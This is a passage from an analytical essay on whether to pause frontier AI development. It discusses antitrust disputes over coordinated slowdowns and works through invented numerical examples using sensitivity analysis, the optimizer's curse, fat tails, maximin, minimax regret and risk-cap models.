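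Fewer competitors could also mean less danger. In Gan's model, going from three racing companies to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, because each has fewer rivals to beat. An estimator should therefore count a loss of competition as both a cost to customers, who pay more, and a possible gain in safety. The gain applies only if one of the leaders drops out, because the failure of a company six months behind would do little to slow the others.

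### The dispute over antitrust law

Companies have reason to support a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, but regulators have reason to distrust it because a cartel would choose the same rule. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

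The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and the division's current head has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recounts. Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

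These assurances mostly concern sharing information about safety. The government's 2014 policy on cybersecurity, which officials offer as a model, covers technical details of threats and defenses. It doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI models or when to release them, as they would have to in a pause agreement.

A court may have to answer the question, because four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on September 18. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on September 12, and that this lowers the value of subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.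 They also cite the July statement by employees of AI companies as a sign that talks had begun months earlier, but a public appeal to governments is weak evidence of a private deal between companies.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge has since refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that decision doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

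ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a pause that Congress orders. An estimator comparing a law with a private agreement should include the chance that a court ends the agreement early. If an agreement had an even chance of lasting six months or being struck down after two months, its expected length would be four months. If it were struck down, the companies could also resume development with less trust in one another than before.

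### Estimators with a stake in the answer

Nearly everyone quoted in this dispute has money or influence at stake. Cohere and Bellamy's institute compete with the companies they criticize. Saglimbene's firm manages more than $1 trillion, much of it presumably in shares that a pause would affect. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and expects to raise at least the $86.2 billion that SpaceX raised in June. A freeze could raise the price of those shares by protecting Anthropic's lead or lower it by slowing growth, so the company's financial interest could bias its estimates in either direction.

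Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. What a company gives up is better evidence of what it believes than what it asks others to do. Suppose that a company worried about catastrophe would call for an industry slowdown 90 percent of the time, and one that wasn't worried would do so 60 percent of the time to protect its lead. Someone who thought the two equally likely would raise the chance that the company was worried only to 60 percent after hearing the call. If worried companies delayed their own models half the time and others a tenth of the time, a delay would raise it to 83 percent. (A company about to sell shares might also delay a model in order to look careful, which would make the delay less informative.)

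Some connections are less obvious. Anthropic helps fund NPR, which disclosed this in its story. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, then checked the output. Readers can rerun the model on a public web page, so a mistake in the calculations would be fairly easy to find, but a bias in the 75 percent risk estimate would be much harder to detect. That estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which sells no AI models but campaigns to slow AI development.

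## Combining the inputs and testing the result

An estimator who has figures for safety, rivals, delayed benefits and the economy can combine them in a few lines of arithmetic. Checking the answer takes much longer, because several kinds of error can reverse it without making any single number look wrong.

### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose the United States is considering a one-year pause that binds only American companies. Without it, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If China matches the pause, both countries gain a year of safety work and the risk falls to 12 percent. If a less careful Chinese company overtakes the American ones instead, the risk rises to 26 percent. All these numbers are invented. If p is the chance that China matches, the risk with the pause, in percent, is

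12p + 26(1 − p) = 26 − 14p

At a 50 percent chance of matching, the pause lowers the risk from 20 to 19 percent. At 40 percent, it raises the risk to 20.4 percent. The break-even chance is 6/14, or about 43 percent. It is below one half because matching removes 8 points of risk, while being overtaken adds only 6.

The other terms in the formula raise the break-even chance. If the value at stake is 100 units, one percentage point of risk is worth one unit. Suppose the pause loses 0.3 units through delayed benefits and 0.1 through economic losses. At a 50 percent chance of matching, it then has a net benefit of 0.6 units, and the break-even chance is 6.4/14, or about 46 percent. On the person-affecting view, with Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans, the loss from delay would rise to about 0.6 units at the real death rate, or 2 units at his rate of one in forty, and the break-even chance would be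 48 or 58 percent respectively.

Nobody can forecast China's response that precisely. The only precedents are a few arms and environmental agreements, none about AI. Even if there had been 49 comparable pauses and rivals had matched about half of them, the standard error of that rate would be 7 percentage points, which is the whole gap between 50 and 43 percent. A forecaster could reasonably defend any figure from 30 to 70 percent, and over that range the pause's effect goes from adding 1.8 percentage points of risk at 30 percent to removing 3.8 at 70 percent.

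### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change each input in turn and hold the others at their starting values:

| Input | Starting value | Range, worst to best for the pause | Net benefit over that range (units) | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China matches | 50% | 30% to 70% | −2.2 to +3.4 | 46% |
| Risk if China matches | 12% | 16% to 8% | −1.4 to +2.6 | 13.2% |
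| Risk if a Chinese company overtakes | 26% | 30% to 22% | −1.4 to +2.6 | 27.2% |
| Risk without a pause | 20% | 15% to 25% | −4.4 to +5.6 | 19.4% |
| Delay and economic costs | 0.4 units | 2 to 0.1 | −1.0 to +0.9 | 1 unit |

Changing any one input within its range can reverse the answer. The break-even values are more useful than the ranges, because the estimator chose the ranges and a wider range makes any input look more important.

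The table also misleadingly makes the risk without a pause look like the most important input. If that risk is 25 percent because AI is more dangerous than the estimator thought, the other two risks should be higher as well. Suppose that a matched pause always multiplies the risk by 0.6 and that being overtaken always multiplies it by 1.3. At a 50 percent chance of matching, the pause then removes a twentieth of the risk, whatever the risk is. Its net benefit rises only from 0.35 units at a 15 percent risk to 0.85 at 25 percent, and is positive at any risk above 8 percent. Two people who put the danger at 10 and 75 percent could therefore agree on this pause if they agreed on how likely China was to match it.

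### Changing inputs together

Several inputs may be wrong at once. If the first three inputs in the table each take their low, middle or high value, there are 27 combinations. The pause comes out ahead in 16 of them. The average net benefit is still 0.6 units, but the results run from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 7.4. (Sixteen out of 27 is not a 59 percent chance that the pause is right, unless the estimator really thinks all the combinations equally likely.)

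That exercise lets every input vary independently, but rivals are more likely to match a pause when they can see that the danger is high. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, with the same 0.6 and 1.3 multipliers as before:

| | Calm world | Alarming world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Chance that China matches | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Risk with the pause | 5.8% | 30.8% | 18.3% |

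The pause lowers the risk to 18.3 percent, because China tends to match it when matching does the most good. An estimator who used only the averages, 20 and 40 percent, would wrongly conclude that the pause raises the risk to 20.4 percent. This error is separate from the selection bias in conditional forecasts, since here the United States pauses in both worlds.

The correlation could also run the other way. The most dangerous AI might also be the most useful to a government that wants to win, and its dangers might be hard to see. If China matched the pause 60 percent of the time in the calm world and 20 percent in the alarming one, the pause would raise the risk to 22.5 percent. The average risk and the average chance of matching are the same in both cases, so an estimator who asks experts for each number separately cannot tell which case applies. Asking how likely China is to match with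 and without a serious AI accident would help.

### Effects left out or counted twice

With a net benefit of 0.6 units, a small omission can change the recommendation. Carlsmith is most concerned that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development. He also worries about giving ground to authoritarian governments, and about a badly run slowdown that provokes a backlash without making anyone safer. Suppose the machinery for enforcing a matched pause creates a 2 percent chance of permanent tyranny, and such tyranny would be 60 percent as bad as a catastrophe. If the chance of matching is 50 percent, the expected harm is 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 units, which cancels the net benefit.

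Other omitted factors favor the pause. Carlsmith guesses that counting further dangers from AI, such as biological weapons and mass unemployment, would on the whole strengthen the case for restraint. A first pause might also leave behind inspectors and working agreements that make a later, more important pause possible.

No search for omitted effects is complete, and people tend to stop looking once they like the answer. People making an estimate can reduce that bias by listing the effects to include before they calculate, and by asking someone who favors the opposite policy to add to the list.

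Double counting is harder to spot because every number may be correct. Suppose experts put the risk after a pause at 19 percent, having already allowed for an even chance that a Chinese company overtakes. The estimator mistakes this for the risk if China matches the pause, and averages it with 26 percent, the risk if a Chinese company overtakes. The result, 22.5 percent, counts the overtaking twice and makes a worthwhile pause look harmful. Costs can be double counted too. If the 0.3 units for delayed benefits include the lives that new drugs would have saved, the economic losses should not include what patients would have paid for those extra years.

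### Trying a different model

Changing the numbers cannot reveal a mistake in the structure of the model. The example assumes that China either matches the pause or overtakes, but China could also continue and stay behind. Suppose the chance of matching is only 30 percent, which gives a risk of 21.8 percent in the original model. If China also has a 30 percent chance of staying behind, with a risk of 17 percent, and a 40 percent chance of overtaking, the overall risk falls to 19.1 percent, and the pause is now worthwhile for someone who is quite pessimistic about matching.

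Carlsmith's own illustration is structured differently because it includes who controls the future. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones the two countries would each create. If p is the chance that the competitor matches your country's decision to go slowly, going slowly carries an extinction risk of 60 − 50p percent, compared with 50 percent for rushing, assuming that a country that rushes gets there first. On extinction alone, the two options break even when p is only 20 percent.

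It rises quickly if the competitor's victory would itself be bad. Taking the shared order to be worth the average of the other two, his probabilities imply:

| Value of the competitor's order, relative to one's own | Chance of matching needed to justify going slowly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 10% | No chance is high enough |

Two people could accept all of Carlsmith's probabilities and still disagree about slowing down if one thinks a Chinese-led world would be nearly as good as an American-led one and the other thinks it would be almost worthless. In the 20/12/26 example, the 26 percent obscures that disagreement.

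A third kind of model leaves out rivals altogether. McAleese, in *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk and that each year of research removes about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about a ten-thousandth of a point a year, so on that comparison delay is clearly better. The one-point gain from a year's delay happens to match the fall from 20 to 19 percent in the invented example, but the match doesn't confirm either figure, because only the invented example allows for being overtaken by a rival.

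### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An estimator who compares several policies and picks the one with the highest total will usually overestimate that policy's value, even if each estimate is right on average, because the winner tends to be a policy whose errors happened to be favorable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size. If several options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will exceed the option's true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

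In the pause example, the 27 combinations have a standard deviation of about 3.3 units. If an estimator compared the AI Futures Project's four policies for the US government and none had any real net benefit, errors of that size would make the highest-scoring policy appear to be worth about 3.4 units, nearly six times the 0.6 units in the example.

Smith and Winkler point out that errors shared by all the options reduce this effect. If three-quarters of the variance came from a common source, such as one forecast of China's behavior used for all four policies, the expected disappointment would be half as large. But a shared error can still mislead anyone deciding whether to pause at all, because overestimating the chance of matching makes all four policies look better than the baseline.

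Real differences between the options also reduce the expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced figures from a faulty simulation. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, and the estimator still picks the wrong option 27 percent of the time.

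Their remedy is to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is what the estimator would have expected before doing the analysis. If policies of this kind usually have net benefits near zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the estimate of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.1. This adjustment does not change an estimate's sign, but it can change how policies rank. A short delay estimated at 1 unit, with an error of 1, shrinks to 0.7, while an international halt estimated at 3 units, with an error of 6, shrinks to 0.2. Ben-Haim (*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019) asks where the estimator should get these probability distributions, which is a fair question about a policy nobody has tried.

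### When extreme outcomes decide the result

The example gives every catastrophe the same value, 100 units. Some outcomes could be much worse, and they can outweigh everything else in the calculation even if their probabilities are small. The economist Martin Weitzman showed why in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Experience tells people little about how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows, so they should allow for a fat tail, meaning that the probability falls slowly. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss has no limit.

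A modeler can impose a limit, but the estimate then depends on the limit chosen. Weitzman's own model sets a floor under consumption, based on how much people would give up to avoid a small chance of civilization ending. The floor is 1 percent of today's consumption if survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, and 0.1 percent if it is worth 1,000 times. He does not claim to know which figure is right.

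Suppose the pause also adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 1,000 units, perhaps a lasting tyranny over a very large future population. Larger harms are possible too, and less likely. The next table gives the net benefit of the pause, starting from 0.6 units, as the estimator includes larger and larger harms:

| Largest harm included (units) | If the chance falls fivefold for each tenfold rise in harm | If it falls twentyfold |
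|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | −0.1 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.9 | 0.41 |

The total settles near 0.4 in the right-hand column, and the pause remains worthwhile. In the middle column the total never settles, so the recommendation depends on where the estimator stops. The difference depends on whether a harm of 100,000 units has a chance of one in 250,000 or one in four million, and no evidence could show which is correct.

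Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, proposes this kind of test, in which the analyst keeps moving the cutoff and checks whether the best policy changes. A town that bans building near an earthquake fault might find that the safe distance is about the same whether it plans for the worst earthquake in a hundred years or in ten thousand. If the distance kept growing as the town planned for rarer earthquakes, there would be no best policy. Nordhaus doubts that many real problems are like that. Under the utility functions Weitzman uses, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact, but real societies accept tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

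Nordhaus also notes that extreme outcomes matter to a decision only if the policy can change them. If tyranny were just as likely without a pause, it would drop out of the comparison. The comparison is hard when an estimator thinks both options have fat tails, because the sign of the result then depends on which tail is fatter.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these tests assume that a correct expected value exists, even if it is hard to find. Some philosophers doubt that one exists. A pause would affect politics, science and the lives of people not yet born for as long as civilization lasts, and most of those effects are impossible to predict.

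In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves separates two versions of the problem and thinks that one is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and therefore changes history. The actual effects are large and do not cancel out, but there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so they cancel out in the expected value. A pause would also change who is born, and on this argument an estimator can ignore that effect.

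In the harder version, there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is charity that saves children's lives, which might make the population larger or smaller, and either change might be good or bad. Similarly, a pause might help rival governments learn to cooperate, or it might give them new powers over science that they would never give up. Assigning each possibility 50 percent would be arbitrary, because the arguments for them are not symmetrical.

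She explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If the evidence permits any chance of matching from 35 to 60 percent, the net benefit of the pause in the example could be anywhere from −1.5 to +2.0 units, and nothing in the evidence favors either end. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines such sets with a rule that an option is acceptable unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set. Under that rule, both pausing and not pausing are acceptable. Making the pause 0.5 units better would break a tie, but here both options would remain acceptable because the net benefit would still range from −1.0 to +2.5.

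Mogensen concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer buying malaria nets to granting wishes to sick children. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. His argument would also apply to vaccines in a pandemic, and hardly anyone hesitates over vaccines because of their effects in a thousand years. But his reasoning may count more against a pause in AI development than against a vaccine, since supporters of a pause often justify it by its effect on the distant future.

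Another answer, which Greaves concedes may be correct, is that a rational person has to settle on a probability and act on it. Different people would reach different conclusions, but each would have an expected value to go by. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, recasts the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which further thought or evidence could easily change. A fragile 50 percent gives the same expected value today as a firm one, but it makes further inquiry more valuable. If a few months of diplomacy were equally likely to move the chance of matching to 30 or 70 percent, the United States could choose to pause only if the chance rose to 70. The expected benefit would rise from 0.6 to 1.7 units, minus any loss from waiting.

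Others think these answers concede too little. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends indeterminate beliefs, which allow a person to decline to say either that one outcome is more likely than another or that the two are equally likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would bring back the problem she thought harmless.

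### Rules of thumb against calculation

Some opponents of a pause think that a calculation this fragile shouldn't decide the matter. Suppose an adviser tells a national leader that censoring one radical professor would do slightly more good than harm, and the leader can find no mistake in the analysis. The leader should probably still refuse, because rules against censorship reflect long experience of harms that such analyses miss. By the same reasoning, governments should not ban a technology because of abstract arguments about its dangers unless the evidence is strong.

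Defenders of the calculation reply that if it omits the usual harms of bans, the estimator should add them, with a wide margin of error, and then follow the result. A hunter who thinks, after weighing everything, that a gun is slightly more likely to injure him than to save him should leave it at home. Requiring a large margin before acting is also risky. A government that pauses only when the estimated net benefit is above 3 units may accept almost 3 percentage points of avoidable catastrophe risk.

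Smith and Winkler's method can combine the two positions, with the rule of thumb as the prior. Suppose the history of technology bans leads someone to expect a net loss of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Combining that with the estimate of 0.6 and its error of 3.3 gives a loss of about 1.6 units, which is much closer to the rule of thumb than to the calculation. If the error were only 0.5, the result would be a gain of 0.3, which is closer to the calculation. The rule of thumb should therefore get the most weight when the calculation is least precise, as it is here.

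Choosing the rule is difficult. "Do not ban new technologies" has worked well for technologies such as bicycles, but governments keep new drugs and aircraft off the market until their makers have shown that they are reasonably safe. That second rule would favor a pause. Neither rule comes from experience with a technology that had a 20 percent chance of ending civilization, and if such a technology had ended a civilization, nobody would have been left to revise the rule.

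## Comparing the options without agreed probabilities

Someone who distrusts technology bans and someone who trusts the calculation start from different priors, and no evidence available today would make them agree. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. Several methods let them compare policies anyway, but each makes its own assumptions, and two of the best known give opposite answers about the same pause in AI development.

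### What must be true for a pause to pay

In a break-even analysis, the analyst picks one uncertain input and finds the value at which the policy's benefits equal its costs. The parties then have to agree only on whether the true value is higher or lower. In an October 2025 report, RAND researchers used this approach to ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

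Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, Jones thinks it could make sense to spend 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. Spending that much roughly breaks even if the money removes the whole risk. If the money removes only a fifth of the risk, the break-even figure is about 1 percent of GDP.

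By the same arithmetic, a pause that cost each American 2 percent of a year's GDP per head would be worth it if it lowered their risk of death by 0.02 percentage points. Most people who worry about AI expect a far larger reduction, but a pause might raise the risk instead, depending on what rivals do.

In the invented example of a one-year American pause, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without the pause, 12 percent if China matches it and 26 percent if a less careful Chinese company overtakes. Leaving out the smaller costs, the chance of matching has to be at least

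(risk if overtaken − risk without a pause) / (risk if overtaken − risk if matched)

which gives the 43 percent found earlier. The parties may also disagree about the 12 and the 26, so a table of break-even values is more useful than a single one:

| Risk if China matches | Overtaking means 22% risk | Overtaking means 26% risk | Overtaking means 35% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14% | 33% | 56% |
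| 12% | 20% | 43% | 65% |
| 16% | 33% | 60% | 79% |

Someone who thinks China is 70 percent likely to match a pause would pause in eight of the nine cases, and someone who says 10 percent would not pause in any of them. Two officials who say 70 and 90 percent don't need to settle on a number in those eight cases, because both would pause.

The method doesn't help when the parties' views fall on both sides of the break-even value, as they would here if one put the chance that China stops at 30 percent and the other at 60. The analyst can also make a policy look good or bad by choosing which input to solve for. "The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a fiftieth of a percentage point" sounds easy to satisfy, while "the pause is worthwhile if China is at least 43 percent likely to stop" sounds hard, though both can describe the same policy. A break-even value is also only as reliable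 as the formula behind it, and this formula leaves out the possibility that China continues but stays behind.

### Planning for the worst case

A government that doesn't want to assign a probability to China matching a pause can use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of pausing is a 26 percent risk. Without a pause, the risk is 20 percent whether or not China would have matched one. Under this rule, the government should not pause.

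Because the rule does not account for how likely the bad case is, it rules out a pause even if China is 99 percent likely to match it, when the expected risk with a pause is about 12 percent.

The rule also uses probabilities, since the 20 and the 26 are chances of catastrophe. Without those probabilities, the worst outcome of every option is a catastrophe, and maximin cannot separate the options. The answer depends, too, on which cases the analyst lists. If a race without a pause might raise the risk to 30 percent, the worst result of not pausing would be 30, and under maximin the government should pause. Maximin can therefore favor the option whose dangers the analyst has studied least.

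The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), thinks the maximin rule usually makes bad regulation but can be attractive under four conditions. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so terrible that preventing it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, so maximin and expected value recommend the same thing. The third is that the risk has a fat tail, and the fourth is that nobody can assign probabilities at all. A pause might meet the last two. Even then, Sunstein would hesitate if preventing the worst case were very expensive or meant giving up very large gains. He calls gains with a small or unknown chance of being enormous "miracles", and treats them as the positive counterpart of worst cases. A lifespan of 1,400 years would be a miracle in this sense. On the person-affecting view, losing it is itself a disaster, so maximin has a worst case to consider whether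 or not development is paused.

### Precaution in international law

The precautionary principle is a legal version of this reasoning. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the principle now extends well beyond the environment. It argues that the principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists.

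It is unclear how much the precautionary principle requires. In its weakest form, it allows a government to act early but does not require it to. For example, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has accepted that governments may in good faith base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. This could help a country defend restrictions on AI products against a trade complaint.

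Other rulings treat precaution as a duty. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues would go further for AI, making developers prove that their products are safe and keeping products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. No developer could meet that standard for extinction risk with today's tests, so it could become an indefinite halt.

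Druzin and colleagues also cite rulings against their position. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI requires its members to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but doesn't require them to impose one.

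Even a firm duty to take precautions would not settle whether to pause. Sunstein has long objected that the precautionary principle could forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. In the 20/12/26 example, pausing risks letting a careless rival overtake, while not pausing leaves a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Both dangers are serious, irreversible and uncertain, so the principle counts against both options.

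The principle gives clearer guidance about cooperation. In a 2001 case over a British nuclear plant, the same tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to share information about the plant's risks and devise ways to deal with them. By analogy, the United States and China should talk first, which could raise the chance of a matched pause.

### Choosing the smallest regret

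Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known how China would respond. The difference is the regret, and the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| | Risk if China would match | Risk if China would overtake | Worst risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12% | 26% | 26% | 6 points |
| No pause | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 points |

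If the government pauses and a Chinese company overtakes, the pause adds 6 points of risk. If the government doesn't pause and China would have matched the pause, it misses an 8-point reduction in risk. The larger regret comes from not pausing, so minimax regret favors pausing, whereas maximin favors not pausing. Including the 0.4 units of delay and economic costs changes the regrets to 6.4 and 7.6, which still favors pausing.

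With two options and two possible responses, minimax regret always picks the same option as treating the responses as equally likely. Someone who uses this rule instead of estimating the chance of matching will therefore act as if that chance were 50 percent.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the government also considers speeding up. Speeding up raises the risk to 25 percent if China would have matched a pause, but lowers it to 17 percent if China was going to race anyway, because the more careful country gets further ahead. The lowest risk against a racing China is now 17 percent, so the largest regret from pausing rises from 6 points to 9. The largest regret from not pausing is still 8, and the largest from speeding up is 13. The government should now leave the pace alone, although the risks from pausing and not pausing have not changed. Anyone who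 can add options to the list can therefore influence the decision.

### Testing a policy across many cases

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for long-range problems such as climate change and water supply. The analyst runs each policy through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it fails, revises it to deal with them, and repeats the test. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most cases, even if another would do better in some.

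A very small version is possible with the 27 combinations tested earlier, which vary the chance that China matches and the two risks that follow from its response. The one-year pause does worse than no pause in 11 of them. Seven of those failures occur when the chance of matching is only 30 percent, and just one when it is 70 percent. The failures suggest a revision, such as a clause that ends the pause early if China hasn't stopped. If that clause prevented three-quarters of the risk added by a Chinese company that overtakes, the results would be:

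| Policy | Combinations in which it does worse than no pause | Largest loss (units) | Largest gain (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | 11 of 27 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Pause with an exit clause | 2 of 27 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

In both remaining failures, China is unlikely to match and a matched pause does little good. The clause depends on the United States finding out in time and companies restarting quickly. It might also tempt China to wait for the pause to end. But even if it cut the chance of matching from 50 to 30 percent, the pause would have a net benefit of about 0.95 units in the middle case, compared with 0.6 for a pause without the clause.

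Gan has run a similar comparison for AI. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan tried several rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, including some in which stronger models make it more productive and some in which the danger continues after the takeoff:

| Rule | Worst effect on the risk of catastrophe | Best effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
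| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 21-point fall | 68-point fall |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 24-point rise | 74-point fall |
| Older models only for AI research | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

The cap has the best single result, but a cautious regulator would prefer the pause or the minimum shares, which lower the risk in all ten versions. That advantage is less secure than it looks, partly because Gan adjusted the rules' settings for each version, whereas a regulator would have to choose them before knowing which version was true. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points. The figures also don't account for rival countries.

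Testing more combinations doesn't protect against a missing mechanism, because every run uses the same model. Counting failures also reintroduces probabilities. An option that fails in two of 27 combinations seems better than one that fails in 11 only to someone who gives the combinations roughly equal weight, and the analyst decides how many of them are pessimistic.

Some researchers at RAND apply the idea of robustness more loosely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country gains a competitive advantage by limiting losses from accidents and misuse, because long-run success depends on AI's benefits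 minus those losses. People who disagree about a pause could support this kind of preparation, but it doesn't settle whether to pause.

### Promising a risk limit and a deadline

A regulator can also look for a rule that stays within set limits whatever the value of an unknown quantity. In Gan's analysis, the unknown is safety productivity, and there are two limits. The rule must keep the hazard of catastrophe below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It must also delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival might take the lead during a longer delay.

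In Gan's takeoff scenario, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap if companies had learned nothing about safety, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes about 2.9 months even if a company uses all its compute for safety, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can meet both the hazard cap and the delay limit.

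Gan then constructs a policy that does keep them at any productivity above 0.69 times the fitted value. This is the strictest policy described earlier, in which companies spend a year on safety alone and then keep putting all their spare compute into it. Nobody knows whether another policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69. Most of the gap exists because the lower figure leaves out step hazard. A company that reaches the final model at full pace faces as much step hazard as state hazard, so it needs one more halving.

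If companies went back to the usual 5 percent for safety after the first year, productivity would have to be at least 1.08 times Gan's fitted value to stay within the cap. The policy would therefore break the cap even if the fitted value is exactly right, though it would leave customers far more service.

The guarantee requires only a minimum for productivity instead of a forecast, but nobody has measured that minimum either. If the regulator relied on 0.69 and the true value was 0.5, one promise would have to be broken. Under the simplest version of the cap, which slows a company down whenever it reaches the cap, development would be 25 months late at half the fitted productivity and 52 months late at a quarter. A rule that fixes the length of a pause or the shares of compute has the opposite weakness, since it keeps to its dates but lets the risk vary.

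Early research may also be less useful for later models. In the main scenario, the constructed policy needs a productivity 21 percent above Gan's theoretical minimum. It needs up to 2.2 times the minimum if half of all safety knowledge is lost as capability rises, and up to 2.9 times if research becomes three times as productive along the way. The minimum is loose in those last two cases, so a better rule might narrow the gap.

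The 0.57 also depends on how dangerous the models are. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 and the regulator keeps the same cap, Gan's formula gives a minimum of about 0.35. (Gan tightens the cap in proportion to the lower risk, which leaves the minimum at 0.57.)

The cap is a weak guarantee. If the hazard stayed at the cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. In the simulations, the constructed policy leaves only an 8 percent risk at the lowest productivity it allows, because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the takeoff. But the regulator has committed only to keeping the hazard under the cap. Gan points out that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the total risk directly.

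In Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), the unknown is instead how people will learn about a technology's dangers. According to Gan's summary, they show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways of learning. A fixed one-year pause does badly if the decisive evidence arrives in month 13, whereas a regulator who can adjust the limit doesn't have to guess that date. But an adjustable limit still works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and companies can't persuade the regulator to interpret it in their favor.

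### Preparing now and deciding later

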